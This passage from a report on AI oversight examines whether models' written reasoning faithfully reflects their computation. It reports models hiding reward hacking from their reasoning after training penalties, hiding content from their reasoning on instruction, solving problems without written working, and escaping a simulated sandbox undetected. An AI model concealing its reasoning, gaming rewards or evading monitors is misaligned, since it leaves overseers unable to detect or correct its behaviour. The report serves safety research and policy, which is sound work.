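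These percentages apply only to cases where a hint changed the answer, and they measure only one kind of failure, leaving out a decisive influence. They do not mean that three quarters of everything Claude wrote was false.

### Newer models and other tests

Measurements of faithfulness from 2026 vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but used only one kind of hint.

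Young's figures do not show an improvement on the 25% and 39% from 2025, because the tests differed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) points out that even on the same transcripts, the result depends on the classifier, the program used to detect whether a passage acknowledges the hint. For example, a model might write, "The user suggests C, but let me check," and then argue for C on other grounds. A lenient classifier would count this as an acknowledgment, but a strict one would not, because the model never wrote that the suggestion influenced its answer. Researchers also have to choose which text to examine, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how a model's chain of thought and its final answer can differ in what they acknowledge.

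Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a researcher can ask whether one river is longer than another, then ask again with the rivers reversed. If a model answers yes both times and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument did not follow from a consistent view of the facts. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

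### Google's accidental experiment

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results, but fails on everything else.

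According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while the features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by those words would have wrongly concluded that its behaviour had greatly improved.

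If the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, and the 26% increase means it took 126 by the end, the number of shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, far less than the drop in incriminating words suggests.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

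### Why penalising an admission hides the problem

Suppose a model earns 10 points whenever its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 4 points on average. A shortcut always passes, so it earns 10. The developer then starts deducting 15 points whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty when an inspection of the program finds a shortcut (70% of the time) |
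|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Under the first penalty, taking a shortcut without mentioning it scores best, so training favours that over honest work. Under the second, the developer penalises the shortcut itself, using evidence that does not depend on the model's admission. Honest work then scores best, and leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning does not raise the score. If inspections found only 30% of shortcuts, a shortcut would still score 5.5 points on average and training would still favour it, but the reasoning would be no less informative than before.

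Companies have a similar incentive to leave information out of their incident reports when prosecutors quote those reports against them. A company's lawyers know what they are leaving out, but training can lead a model to omit information from its written reasoning without anyone, including the model, intending to conceal it.

Training can also change the written reasoning indirectly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Even a developer that reads the reasoning only to find and fix flaws in its training tasks may, over many runs, unintentionally select models whose reasoning reveals fewer flaws. Using the reasoning to stop a harmful action is less risky than using it to decide what to reward in training, although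 the two uses are hard to keep entirely separate.

A model's written reasoning can become less faithful even when training does not target it directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites research in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Developers might therefore do better to train deliberately for informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training made models easier to monitor, including some whose monitorability had declined, and links the gains to greater faithfulness. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training.

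The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also concedes that directly supervising a model's reasoning could improve safety enough to justify making that reasoning harder to monitor, as do Korbak and colleagues.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning because it can reveal an intention to misbehave before the model acts. Models caught cheating in experiments have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

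The paper gives two reasons why a model might reveal such things. First, models tend to reason in writing even when the task does not require it, a habit they learn from human text and could lose. Second, some tasks do require it. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that process information through a fixed number of layers. Results from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes them down and reads them again. A calculation with enough consecutive steps must therefore pass through the text, much as a person needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

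This distinction weakens the most pessimistic reading of the hint test. A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without writing it down, so the test mainly measures the model's tendency to mention what it uses. Planning a long cyberattack takes many dependent steps, and the model may be unable to complete them without writing some out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by a team led by Scott Emmons at Google DeepMind, tested this idea and reached the conclusion stated in its title. On this view, the written reasoning can be an incomplete record of the computation and still contain enough of the plan to alert someone.

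Partly faithful reasoning is much better at revealing misconduct than at ruling it out. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 10 of every 100 tasks, mentions it in four of those ten, and never mentions one it did not take. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch four shortcuts that might otherwise be missed. But six of the 96 tasks with innocent-looking reasoning also contain a shortcut, so finding nothing suspicious lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 10% to about 6%. Korbak and colleagues also warn against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety. Some dangerous actions may also need so little reasoning that a model can take them without writing any of it down.

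### A weakening guarantee

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and newer models can do more. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the earlier models tested. Many harmful tasks that once required written reasoning may therefore no longer require it.

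AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Davies and Bearman note press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, in which information can pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. This would allow the model to do longer calculations without writing them out. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

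Monitoring only an agent's actions is not a sufficient substitute for monitoring its reasoning. In another AISI test, models with their safeguards switched off tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

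### What developers report

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Davies and Bearman examined what the three leading American developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Developer | What it has reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and has more control over what it writes in its reasoning |
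| Anthropic | Unfaithful reasoning persists in its recent models but is becoming less common in more powerful ones |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but its reasoning is still legible and informative |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning "a core goal of the research program". The company says the model Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI concludes that it also needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

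The disclosure brought OpenAI considerable criticism, but the company released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman take this to suggest that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to protect readable reasoning. A competitor might also conclude from the criticism that it is safer to measure less.

Davies and Bearman want every developer to report five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor compared with seeing actions alone. Each item has been reported by at least one of the three companies, but none has reported all five. Google DeepMind does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard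 to compare.

Davies and Bearman recommend assessing faithfulness with several tests instead of a single score. The hint test can detect a justification written for an answer the model had already reached. Researchers can check whether an answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance falls. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance falls, that would suggest the exact wording carried hidden information.

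### Who may read it, and what the rules require

Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend publishing every chain of thought, even though this transparency could let users report problems that a developer had missed. If customers could read the reasoning, developers would be under pressure to train it to look safe and to avoid legal or reputational trouble, and that training could make it less informative. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous information, and competitors can use it to train their own models.

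Giving a few qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning avoids much of this pressure. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, several developers gave the research organisation METR access to the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may grant such access when proportionate to a specific purpose. Outsiders with the raw text can repeat a developer's tests instead of having to trust the published scores, as everyone else must.

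Davies and Bearman describe the developers' current disclosures as voluntary. California's SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests, does not specifically require a measure of faithfulness. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on access, since its signatories generally agree to let independent evaluators see a model's chains of thought, where these are available, as part of monitoring after release. But a company can give that access without publishing a faithfulness score or promising to keep the reasoning readable. In Britain, AISI wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform technical standards, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.
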